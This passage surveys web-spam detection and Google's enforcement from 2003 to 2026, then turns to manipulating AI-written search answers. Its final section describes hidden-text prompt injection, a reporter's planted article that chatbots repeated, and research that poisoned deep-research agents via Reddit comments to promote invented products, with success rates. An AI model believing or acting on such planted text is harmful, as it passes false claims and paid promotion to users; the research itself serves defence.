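These studies produced some of the first estimates of how much spam there was. Their figures are close, although the researchers counted different things.

| What the researchers judged | Share judged spam |
|---|---|
| 1,000 sites from AltaVista's index, August 2003, chosen to favor high PageRank | 13.5% |
| 1,000 pages from the .de domain, April 2004, chosen to favor high PageRank | 16.5% |
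| 17,168 English pages from MSN Search's crawl, August 2004, chosen at random | 13.8% |
| 5,344 hosts from the .uk domain, 2002, chosen to favor high PageRank | 16% of hosts, 6% of their pages |

The last row shows how much the share of spam depends on whether hosts or pages are counted. A host is roughly a website, and the spam hosts were smaller than the others, so spam made up a much lower share of pages than of hosts. The share varied even more by language and domain. Ntoulas and colleagues estimated that spam made up about 25% of French pages, 22% of German pages and 70% of pages in the .biz domain. They found none in their sample from .edu, which American universities use.

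The MSN figure is the best estimate for English pages because it comes from a large random sample, but it is probably too low for the web as a whole. MSN's crawler favored well-connected pages and discarded or downgraded some of the spam it detected. None of these figures measures how often people ran into spam, which depends on how high the spam pages ranked and for which queries.

### Combining words and links

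Text and links had different weaknesses, so it made sense to use both. Becchetti and colleagues first tested detectors based only on links, using the 2002 collection of .uk hosts. One of their measures, Truncated PageRank, leaves out the score a page receives from pages within a few clicks. A link farm's pages are close to their target, so many spam hosts lost a large part of their score. Another measure estimated how many supporters each host had at different distances, because a farm has many supporters close by but fewer than expected further away.

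Simple link counts alone found 73% to 74% of the spam hosts in this collection and wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the normal ones. Adding more elaborate measures (PageRank, TrustRank, Truncated PageRank and the supporter counts) raised detection to 80% or 81%, with a false-positive rate of 1% to 3%.

The combined detector used a newer collection, WEBSPAM-UK2006, drawn from 77.9 million .uk pages crawled in May 2006. The table shows its results with text alone, links alone, and both together.

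| Features used | Spam hosts found | Normal hosts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64.9% | 3.7% |
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% |
| Text and links | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Text and links, plus predictions for neighboring hosts | 88.4% | 6.3% |

Adding text features didn't catch more spam than using links alone, but it kept many honest sites from being wrongly flagged. The method in the last row also uses the tendency of spam hosts to cluster together. Hosts that link to spam are mostly spam themselves, while most normal hosts get few links from spam. The program first classifies every host, then uses the classifications of each host's neighbors to improve its own. A spammer can weaken this method by getting links from normal hosts, but it makes spam sites that link mainly to each other easier to detect.

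False alarms were still a problem. Becchetti and colleagues report an F-measure, a combined score for precision and recall, of 0.763 for their best detector. Its recall was 88.4%, which implies a precision of about 67%, so about one in three of the hosts the detector flagged was honest. A search company could use the results to choose which hosts its staff should check first, but could hardly remove every flagged host automatically.

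### What the test collections left out

Until 2006, researchers mostly tested their detectors on private collections, so nobody could tell whether one detector was better than another or had just been given easier pages. WEBSPAM-UK2006 was the first public collection that included both page contents and links and had been labeled by a large group of people. Two volunteers independently judged each host. About 62% of the 6,552 judgments were "normal", 22% were "spam" and 11% were "borderline", and the volunteers couldn't decide in the remaining 5%.

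Becchetti and colleagues used only hosts on which the two judges agreed in their tests, along with hosts in domains they assumed to be free of spam, such as police.uk. That gave them reliable labels but removed many of the hard cases, which a search engine still has to rank. A detector would probably make more mistakes on a live index than its published error rates suggest.

The collection was also a snapshot from May 2006, when spammers were building pages to beat search engines, not the detectors that researchers later trained on those pages. Researchers could improve a method on the same hosts for years without learning how long it would work once spammers adapted to it. To find out, a search company would have had to deploy the detector and watch how spammers responded, and Gyöngyi and colleagues noted that the companies' own techniques were often proprietary. Becchetti and colleagues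 thought the next improvements might come from toolbar data and search-result clicks, which the search companies already had.

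## Penalties and rule changes by the search companies, 2003–2026

Even a good detector flags some honest sites, and the search company has to decide what to do with the sites it flags. It can ignore a signal, so that a bought link or a repeated keyword stops counting. It can demote sites by algorithm, using a program that lowers the ranking of every site with certain features. Or it can impose a manual action, a penalty that its staff apply to one site after looking at it.

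Suppose the camera shop would rank tenth on its merits but has reached third place with bought links. If Google ignores the links, the shop goes back to tenth. If an algorithm demotes the shop, it may fall to fiftieth and stay there until the algorithm runs again and finds the links gone. A manual action can remove the shop from the results, usually until the owner removes the links and a reviewer accepts his request for reconsideration. Nofollow was a way of ignoring links, and Google's cut to SearchKing's score in 2002 was an early manual action.

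### Florida, 2003

In mid-November 2003, many commercial sites vanished from Google results they had led for months. Members of the forum WebmasterWorld called the change "Florida". Most of the sites that fell had tried to rank for particular phrases, such as "real estate" with the name of a town, by repeating them in titles, headings and anchor text. Google did not explain the change in any detail, so site owners ran experiments to work out what it was.

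One experiment used the minus sign, which excludes pages containing a given word from a Google search. A search for "camera lenses -qwzxy" should return the same pages as "camera lenses", because no page contains "qwzxy". For some weeks after the Florida update, searches like this returned nearly the old results. Google seemed to treat certain queries differently, and the extra word apparently kept it from recognizing them. Daniel Brandt, a critic of Google, built a tool that compared the two lists and counted how many of the former top 100 pages were missing. For some commercial phrases, most of them were missing.

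Those counts measure how many pages dropped in the rankings, but not whether searchers were worse off. Some of the owners who complained ran honest shops and had lost their rankings just before Christmas. An algorithm that penalizes repeated phrases can easily demote a lens shop that has good reason to mention lenses often.

### BMW and J.C. Penney

In February 2006, Google manually removed BMW's German site, bmw.de, from its search results. The site had doorway pages full of phrases such as "used car", and a script redirected visitors to pages with more pictures and much less text. Google's Matt Cutts confirmed the removal on his blog and described it as part of a push against spam in languages other than English. BMW took the doorway pages down, and Google restored the site within days. A long ban would have hurt Google too, since most people who search for "BMW" want BMW's site.

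J.C. Penney, an American department store, kept its rankings much longer. Over the Christmas season of 2010 it ranked at or near the top for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other queries, and it outranked Samsonite for "Samsonite carry on luggage". The *New York Times* asked Doug Pierce, a search optimizer, to find out why. He found 2,015 pages that linked to Penney's site from phrases such as "evening dresses". Most of the pages were on sites unrelated to clothes, including one about nuclear engineering.

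David Segal reported the case in "The Dirty Little Secrets of Search" in the *Times* in February 2011. Penney's average position for 59 search terms was 1.3 on 1 February. It fell to 4 on 8 February, as an algorithm change began to take effect, and to 52 on 10 February, after a manual action. Penney denied any part in placing the links and fired its search consultants. Its rankings recovered after about 90 days.

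Cutts told Segal that Google had already caught Penney's site breaking its rules three times, most recently that November. The site still held first place through the busiest shopping weeks of the year. Google acted decisively only after a newspaper showed it the evidence, and few spammers attract that kind of attention.

### Panda, 2011

Content farms paid writers a few dollars an article to cover whatever people were searching for. Their pages used the words people searched for in readable sentences and hid nothing, so detectors for keyword stuffing or cloaking found little. Google responded with a change to its rankings, launched in the United States in February 2011 and named Panda after the engineer Navneet Panda.

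Amit Singhal, who led Google's ranking work, and Cutts described Panda's origins to *Wired*. Google showed sites to outside raters and asked them, for example, whether they would trust a site with a credit card or give their children medicine it recommended. Engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from the rest. Panda was another proxy metric, but one fitted to human judgments of quality.

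Google said Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries. Google also had a partly independent check on the change from its recently released browser extension, which let people block sites from their results. Panda had not used the extension's data, yet it demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. Sistrix estimated that the article sites EzineArticles and Suite101 lost about 90% of their visibility in Google. eHow, one of the best-known content farms, gained visibility at first and lost heavily only after a second version of Panda in April.

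Panda scored whole sites, so a carefully written article on a poor site dropped in the rankings along with the site's other pages. Owners who deleted weak pages had to wait for Google to run Panda again before their rankings could recover.

### Penguin, negative SEO and the disavow tool

On 24 April 2012, Google launched Penguin, which lowered the rankings of sites that used link schemes and keyword stuffing, much as Panda had done to sites with thin articles. Google estimated that a regular user would notice the change in about 3.1% of English queries and about 5% of Polish ones, because there was more spam in Polish.

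Earlier, a site owner who bought links mostly risked wasting his money. Penguin could leave him worse off than if he had bought nothing. Let g be his gain from links that Google doesn't detect, q the chance of detection, k the cost of the links, and L his loss if Google demotes the site. His expected profit is:

if Google ignores the links it detects: (1 − q)g − k

if Google demotes the site: (1 − q)g − qL − k

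Suppose the camera shop's owner pays $100 for links that would bring in $1,000, Google detects such links 80% of the time, and a demotion would cost him $2,000. If Google only ignores the links it detects, he still makes $100 on average. If Google also demotes the shop, he loses $1,500 on average.

However, a link carries no reliable record of who paid for it, so a rival can spend the same $100 on bad links to the shop. Optimizers call this negative SEO. If a tenth of the shop's lost sales go to the rival, he gains $200 when the attack works, and his expected profit is $60. If Google only ignored bad links instead of penalizing the shop, the rival would lose his $100, and any links that Google missed would help the shop.

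Google had told site owners in its help pages that a competitor could do "almost nothing" to harm their rankings. In 2012 it changed the wording to say that it "works hard" to prevent such harm. That spring, members of one optimizers' forum claimed to have pushed down two sites by pointing masses of links at them, a tactic known as negative SEO. The sites did fall, but rankings move for many reasons and nobody ran a controlled test. How often negative SEO worked is unknown, but competitors had a reason to try it. Site owners who had never bought a link now had to worry about who linked to them.

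In October 2012 Google released a disavow tool, a few months after Microsoft's Bing had done the same. A site owner uploads a list of pages or sites whose links he doesn't want counted, and Google treats those links much as if they carried a nofollow label. This gave victims a remedy, but they first had to find the bad links, and they could disavow good ones by mistake. Even after they disavowed the bad links, the demotion stayed in place until Penguin's next run. The longest wait between runs was nearly two years, from October 2014 to September 2016.

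In September 2016, Google changed Penguin to run continuously and to discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site. This removed most of the reward for pointing bad links at a rival's site, but also most of the deterrent against buying links. The shop owner in the example could again expect a profit of $100 from doing so. Google kept manual actions for link schemes, so he still risked a penalty, but only if an employee looked at his site.

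### What enforcement did to spammers

A drop in the rankings doesn't show whether a site's owner gave up. In *Search + Seizure* (2014), Wang, Der and colleagues studied the business behind the rankings of sites selling counterfeit luxury goods. They crawled search results for eight months, identified 52 spam campaigns, and recorded how well each one placed its pages in searches for sixteen luxury brands. They then compared those placements with the number of orders the counterfeit shops received.

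Many of these shops numbered their orders in sequence, so researchers could place two test orders some time apart and estimate from the difference how many orders had come in between. They used these estimates to check whether demoting a campaign's pages, or seizing a shop's domain name through the courts, reduced sales. Both measures could reduce sales, but neither covered enough of the trade or came quickly enough to shut it down. After a seizure, a campaign could point its doorway pages at a new domain.

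In *Juice*, an earlier study from the same group, Wang, Savage and Voelker found even less sign of pressure. They infiltrated GR, a botnet of hacked websites whose operator used keyword stuffing and cloaking to send searchers to scams such as fake antivirus software. Operators of e-mail spam botnets constantly have to replace machines that defenders clean up, but GR was modest in size and lost few sites, which suggested that hardly anyone was trying to remove them.

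Some spam of this kind still reached the top of the results a decade later. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) describes how spammers exploit pages, such as a site's search page, that repeat text from their web address. A spammer writes an advertisement into an address on a reputable site and spreads the link until a crawler indexes the page. According to the paper, on 26 September 2023 all of Google's top 20 results for a Chinese query meaning "USA diploma" were such pages promoting fake certificates. This is one query on one day, and probably an unusually bad case, but it shows that spammers could still fill the whole first page.

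### SpamBrain

Google now does most of this work with SpamBrain, a machine-learning system launched in 2018. In December 2022, Google began using SpamBrain to detect sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on. SpamBrain then cancels the credit from those links, as Penguin has done since 2016.

Google reported that SpamBrain caught nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021. This nearly thirtyfold rise over two years could mean that SpamBrain got better, that spammers made more sites, or both. Google hasn't published how many spam sites SpamBrain missed, which one would need to know to tell these explanations apart. Google also says that more than 99% of visits from its results are free of spam, but that figure depends on its own definition of spam and its ability to recognize it.

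### The rules of March 2024

On 5 March 2024 Google announced three new spam policies. Each deals with a way of getting a signal cheaply.

Google's rule on scaled content abuse covers sites that publish many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and offer readers little. Its older rule focused on text generated by programs. The new one applies however the pages are made, so Google does not have to prove that a machine wrote them. Google's examples include AI-generated pages and scraped, machine-translated and stitched-together text.

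Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed domain name for its remaining reputation. Links to the old site often stay in place for years, so a spammer who buys the name takes over those links in bulk without posting any comment spam. Google's examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's site. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026), Google's John Mueller confirmed in December 2026 that a domain's spammy history can cause problems "for a while", even under a new owner with a new website.

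The third policy dealt with site reputation abuse, which optimizers call parasite SEO. Google generally presumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its domain. This helps it rank new pages that nobody has linked to yet, but it also gives outside companies a reason to pay for space on reputable sites. For example, a medical site can host an outside company's page about casinos, which then ranks far higher than it would on its own domain.

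Google imposed many manual actions within days of the announcement. Ian Nuttall, a website owner who was monitoring about 49,000 sites, found that more than 800 of them had disappeared from Google's index. Google had predicted that its changes that spring would cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. In April it reported a 45% reduction.

### The spam updates of 2026

Google's systems change all the time, but the company announces the larger changes. A spam update improves the automated systems that detect spam, including SpamBrain, according to Digital Matters' *What Is a Google Spam Update?* (2026). A core update changes how Google ranks pages in general. Google's status page lists four spam updates in 2026:

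| Start | Time to roll out |
|---|---|
| 24 March | 19 hours, 30 minutes |
| 24 June | 2 days, 1 hour |
| 18 August | 2 days, 16 hours |
| 24 September | 13 days, 16 hours |

The same page lists one spam update in 2025, three in 2024, one in 2023 and two in 2022, so 2026 had the most, with four. Search Engine Roundtable's *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026), which covers the month to 2 December, does not list a fifth spam update.

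Google said little about what these updates targeted. It called the March update "a normal spam update," and PPC Land (2026) reports that it used the same words in August. Counting updates is a poor way to measure enforcement, because one large update could have more effect than four small ones. Google also rewrote its spam rules in May 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate AI-written answers.

Core updates can also hurt low-value pages. Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, compared the core update of 10 to 24 November 2026 to Panda because of the losses among subdomains and folders of pages built from templates. Google did not make that comparison in its announcement, where it described a regular update meant to surface relevant and satisfying pages.

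### The split in Europe

Google began enforcing its site reputation policy in the United States in May 2024 and in Europe the following January. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) quotes the search optimizer Christian Kunz, who saw that a search for discount codes in Germany, which had previously returned many news sites, now showed no third-party content near the top.

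News publishers had been earning money from those pages. In a typical arrangement, an outside company runs a coupon section under the newspaper's name, and the two share the income. One such company, ActMeraki, complained to the European Commission. On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts special duties on the largest online platforms. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the case concerned Articles 6(5) and 6(12), which require fair and non-discriminatory treatment in ranking and in access to the search engine. The Commission said the policy seemed to hit "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money. Google replied that it was fighting spam.

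A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $100 billion in one quarter of 2026, so its maximum penalty would have been tens of billions of dollars. On 28 August 2026, in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy*, Google announced that from 30 August its manual actions under the policy would no longer affect searches made in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein.

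Whether the penalty applies depends on the searcher's location, not the site's. Suppose an American newspaper hosts camera lens reviews that an outside company wrote to profit from the paper's reputation, and Google's staff impose a manual action on that section. Someone searching in Boston will find the reviews far down the list or not at all, but the penalty doesn't apply for someone searching in Berlin. Google may instead class the section as separate from the rest of the newspaper, so that in time it ranks on its own merits.

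Google still punishes the section outside the EEA, but inside the EEA it only stops presuming that the section is as good as the rest of the newspaper. Google made the same change to Penguin in 2016, though by choice. The European remedy is gentler on publishers and directly addresses the presumption that made the abuse work, but it is slower. According to Google's policy page, separation isn't automatic, and a separated section doesn't lose the main site's signals at once. Until it does, the outside company's reviews may keep benefiting from the newspaper's name.

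Reactions to the change matched earlier positions. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor the new one. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, treats the change as evidence that the law makes search results worse. Because the policy now differs between the EU and elsewhere, researchers could test that claim by running the same queries in both places and comparing the results.

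Reuters also reported that the policy would not change outside the EEA. The penalty did stay the same there, but Google seems to have softened the test for it in every region. In November 2024 it had said that no amount of involvement by the host site could make third-party content acceptable if the aim was to exploit the site's ranking. Under the 2026 text, which applies worldwide, the test is whether the host contributed enough input or editorial oversight for the section to count as part of the site. Reviewers look at the design, the quality, the named authors, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. A coupon section that a newspaper edits and links to from its home page will probably pass, but an unsigned article about cannabis oil that was copied from a marketplace and is missing from the site's menus will probably fail.

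The shopkeepers who lost their places in Google's rankings in November 2003 had no warning. Britain's competition regulator now requires Google to give site owners advance notice of changes that may shift rankings significantly for British users. Google announced its December 2026 core update ahead of time, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Ranking Volatility Calm Before The Storm* (2026) expresses doubt that it would have done so without the requirement.

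### Did the results get better?

"Is Google Getting Worse?" (2024), by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, is the best-known outside study. They tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimized, carried more affiliate links (which pay the site a commission on sales) and showed signs of poorer writing. Most of the reviews in the search results used affiliate links, though only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Updates against spam had a visible but short-lived effect.

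Despite the title, the study found that Google's results had improved somewhat over the year. It covered only searches for product reviews, where commissions give people the strongest reason to manipulate rankings. Google objected that such searches don't represent search as a whole. The data predate the March 2024 rules, so the study can't show whether those rules worked.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) comes closer to testing them. The researchers ran the same queries repeatedly from October 2023 and rated the quality of the domains in the results. By March 2024, a query returned only 35.7% of the addresses it had returned in October. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study, and the researchers concluded that these had no large effect on average domain quality. Those totals match Google's own list of updates only if they include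 the March 2024 updates, which Google claimed cut low-quality content by 45%.

The two findings could both be true. Google counted pages that met its own unpublished definition of low quality, while the researchers scored whole domains. If a better page replaced a poor one on a similar domain, the change would count as progress only by Google's method. The researchers also pointed out that averages can hide changes in particular kinds of query. Still, most of the results changed and their average quality hardly did, which is a reason to be cautious about the 45% figure.

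It has since become harder for outsiders to check Google's claims. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, replacing some of the tracked sites with forums and social media. One tracking company found this on 8% of its pages, and Ahrefs put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. *User First Intelligence* adds that Ahrefs has been cleaning up its past results. Google's spam policies forbid automated queries made without permission, so it has grounds for blocking these programs. But studies of the September spam update or the November core update that used tracking data may have relied on partly false results.

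## Manipulating AI-written search answers, 2023–2026

Spammers used to compete for places in a list of search results. For many searches, people now read an answer written by a language model, and some never look at the list. Researchers use the term "generative engine" for a system that retrieves web pages and has a model write one answer from them. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT when it searches the web, and Baidu's assistant Wenxin. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means trying to get these engines to cite a page or name a brand.

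### How a generative engine uses web pages

When someone asks a question, the engine runs one or more web searches and collects the pages it finds, or just the short excerpts shown in the search results. It gives this text and the question to a language model, which writes an answer and cites some of the pages.

Google describes the sources of its AI Overviews as "top web results". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, using 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Nearly 30% of the domains cited in the Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared individual pages in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. An Overview cited about nine sources on average, and only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the Overview or the first page of results appeared in both.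 A high ranking therefore doesn't guarantee a citation, and Google often cites pages that don't rank high.

Even the tenth link in a list of search results gets a few clicks, but an AI-written answer to "Where should I buy a used Nikon lens?" might name only three shops, and the fourth gets nothing. The engine may cite the camera shop owner's page, which brings him some visitors, or name his shop in the answer, which helps him even if nobody clicks. It can also do only one of these, for instance by citing his page but recommending a competitor.

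Suppose he plants a sentence praising his shop on some page. Then:

chance that the answer names the shop = chance that the engine retrieves the sentence × chance that the answer names the shop once the engine has retrieved it

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) uses this formula to measure attacks. The formula works for the invented businesses in the experiments because an engine could have found them only in the planted text. But a real shop might appear in the answer even without the planted sentence.

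### The origin of GEO

Aggarwal and colleagues named generative engine optimization (GEO) in a 2023 paper, which they presented at a conference in Barcelona in 2024. They tested ways of rewriting a page and, according to Zhang and colleagues, showed that quotations, statistics, citations and an authoritative tone can affect whether a source appears in a generated answer.

That research was mostly about the second factor in the formula. Zhang and colleagues point out that GEO studies largely used fixed sets of top search results, so the engine had already found the page. Getting an engine to find a page is the old problem of search optimization. Grossman and colleagues say the evidence that GEO works is contested.

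Generative engine optimization (GEO) is as hard to separate from spam as SEO was. Adding sources and test results to a lens guide is good editing because it makes the guide more useful. But invented statistics may also make a model more likely to use the guide, and they are much easier to produce than real test results.

### Why hidden text can work again

If a search engine gives a language model the text in a page's code without checking what a browser would show, the model reads the hidden words too, as the crawlers of the 1990s did. Hidden words could only raise a keyword count then, but a language model responds to their meaning, so a hidden sentence can make a false claim about a product. It can also tell the model what to write, which security researchers call prompt injection.

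Rendering the page still exposes such text. The site's owner may not have put it there. Google warns that hackers add hidden text to other people's pages, where search engines can read it but the owner may not notice.

Spammers have less need to hide text than they used to, though, because someone who reads only the engine's answer never sees the page. The tests and campaigns described below all used ordinary visible text.

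### The hot dog test

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his own website. SoylentNews' *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, which reposts his account, quotes him as saying every word was a lie. He based the ranking on a nonexistent South Dakota championship and put himself first.

Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating Germain's claims. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*. Some of the answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so he added "this is not satire" to it, which seemed to help.

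Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on Germain's topic, so he had hardly any competition. An ordinary search engine would probably have put his article first too, but the searcher would have seen that his claim about himself came from his own website, which is easy to miss in an AI-written answer.

Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, showed the BBC a more worrying example. When he asked Google about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, its AI answer included information taken straight from press releases on paid distribution services. Clinics compete hard for those patients, so this was a contested search topic. However, it is only one query, and Chatha was looking for a bad result when he chose it.

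### Planting text on pages that agents often read

Deep-research agents are generative engines that run many searches for one question and write a long report with references. One might expect so many searches to make any single page unimportant. Zhang and colleagues found that the same pages kept coming back. They measured this with a page's recurrence:

recurrence of a page = number of questions for which the agent retrieves it ÷ number of questions asked on the topic

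Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved were on sites where users write or upload the content, most often Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-created page that came up for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

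Anyone can comment on a Reddit thread, so a spammer could use one popular thread to influence answers to many questions without knowing how people would phrase them. Zhang and colleagues simulated this without posting anything on the web. Their program intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. For each topic, it edited the excerpt from one page, adding a sentence of about 13 words that praised an invented business or product.

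| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the sentence | Reports naming the invented entity | Share of the first group that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate in the last column, 38% to 51%. Counting all the reports, the rate was 22% to 37%, which is still high for one sentence on one page.

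The simulation made the spammer's task easier in one way, because the program always put the planted sentence in the search engine's excerpt. A real excerpt shows only a line or two of a long thread, and a commenter can't choose which. In a second, more realistic test, the researchers used the three most frequently retrieved Reddit threads for each topic and gave the agents the full text, with a planted passage of about 130 words at the end. The passage made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of reports named the invented entity.

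The results also varied by subject. Among runs that received the planted sentence, 45% to 100% of reports recommended an invented roadside-assistance company, depending on the agent, but no more than 30% recommended an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were more likely to discount claims about an unknown coin. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the agents retrieved so few user-written pages that none received the sentence.

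All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer one might be harder to manipulate. The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without posting false claims on the live web, so they counted how often those agents cited user-written pages. These pages received about 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, compared with 3 of the 748 in OpenAI's. The simulation also left out moderators, who might delete such a comment before a search engine indexed it.

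After an early draft of the paper became public, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized that people were already trying this there and changed their moderation. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of Co-STORM's reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

This is a form of comment spam, but nofollow doesn't stop it, because a GEO spammer wants the model to read the text and doesn't need a link.

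Detectors that look for odd text fail too. In 2006, Ntoulas and colleagues caught some spam by its unlikely phrases, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the planted text read more smoothly than ordinary Reddit posts. A filter for unnatural language would therefore have tended to discard the honest posts and keep the spam. Blocking Reddit and seven similar sites stops attacks through those sites. The researchers say it makes reports worse, because people share first-hand experience there, but their quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score is poor at detecting this kind of loss. Even if they are right, they have little evidence of how much worse blocking makes the reports.

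### A network of paid articles in China

On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer-rights program on China's state broadcaster exposed a GEO service that had, within days, made major AI assistants recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadcast and maps one of the operations that sell such recommendations. It is the largest study so far of both the people who supply the articles behind these recommendations and the AI engines that cite those articles.

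They began by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. The accounts that published them, on the video site Bilibili and the news platform 360kuai, were the only ones the researchers knew for certain to be in the business. Bilibili also hosts written articles. From there the search had four steps:

1. Collect the articles an account has published and pick out the names of likely clients.
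2. Search the platforms for other accounts with those names in their headlines.
3. Accept an account into the network if it has published since the start of 2025 and shows a sign of coordination. It might promote several clients, share headlines with another account, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
4. Repeat the process with the new accounts.

They also searched Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by Baidu. After removing genuine news outlets, they had the article histories of 1,985 accounts, containing 466,357 articles that they classed as paid promotion, or "placements".

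Only the vendor knows how many of those articles clients paid for. Just 11% have an identified client's name in the headline. The researchers inferred the rest from the wording of headlines, a text classifier and each account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles. In a sample of 72 accounts, about 92% of those accepted by the researchers' rule belonged to the network. The rule is less certain than that figure suggests, because the sample included only seven ordinary accounts and the rule wrongly accepted five of them. On the other hand, the researchers estimate that their search reached only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts it could have found.

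Of the placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services such as bicycles, cat food, skin cream and exam courses. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, pornography and fake certificates. The typical article was a listicle, a ranked list of recommendations with the client at the top, written to answer a question such as which liver tablets are best. Listicles grew from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but the median one on Bilibili had nine followers.

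### How the network compares with a link farm

The network resembles a link farm. One operation seems to control many pages that exist to promote something else, and it makes them from templates. The most common headline, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle creams, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Pairs of accounts copied headlines from one platform to another, typically within about half an hour.

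But the articles don't need links, and the vendor doesn't have to buy domain names or build up PageRank, because the accounts are on large platforms that engines already search. A casino page on a medical site benefits from the site's reputation in much the same way. A link farm was useful only if people clicked on the page it promoted, but an article that no person reads can still supply the words of an answer that thousands of people read.

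Each article looks harmless by itself, so Tang and colleagues recommend looking for coordination, much like SpamRank, which examined all the pages supporting a target. For a typical lesser-known client on Bilibili, at least two accounts posted about the client in 61.5% of the weeks when any account did, compared with 29.4% expected from random timing.

An engine could use these signals to avoid counting one source several times. Suppose it retrieves nine pages about camera shops, and four are near-copies praising the same shop. Merging the copies would reduce that shop's support from four pages in nine to one in six.

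### What the engines cited and whom they named

In October 2026 the researchers put ten questions to nine generative engines, generally three times each. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations in categories where the network had clients. They then tried to trace the 1,580 pages that the engines cited in reply to those nine and that they could still retrieve. They did this at three levels of strictness:

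- **Strict, 4.5% of the pages:** an account in the network published the page.
- **Extended, 7.2%:** the page also counts if its headline matches one of the network's articles for the same client, or its byline names one of the accounts. This catches copies on other sites.
- **Broad, 20%:** any page that names the client counts too, including honest reviews.

The true share of pages from the network probably lies between the first and last figures. In a second round, they asked about 14 other clients with long-running campaigns and counted how often the answers named each client and how often they named a leading brand in the same category.

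| Engine | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | too few answers | too few answers |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
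| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin cited the network most, mainly through Baijiahao, which has the same owner as Wenxin. The paper reports that every engine cited the network's articles, but for ChatGPT this is true only at the broad level, which counts independent coverage together with the network's articles. The researchers also tested older models of ChatGPT and Gemini through programming interfaces, so the figures may not match what people see in the apps.

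Across the eight engines with enough answers, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named the category leader. That looks like a good result for little-known brands, but the study can't show how much of it the placements caused. Some clients also had genuine coverage, and nobody measured how often the engines would have named them without the campaign. To find out, someone would have to pick products at random, buy articles for half of them and compare the answers.

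The evidence that the placed articles affected answers is mixed. In the first round, 59% of answers named the client when at least one cited page did, compared with 15% when none did. But a well-known brand would show the same pattern without any spam. Clients with more placements were no more likely to appear in answers. A few articles may be enough, with the rest adding nothing, or the articles may matter less than vendors claim. The category made a large difference. Engines named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four others, including cat food.

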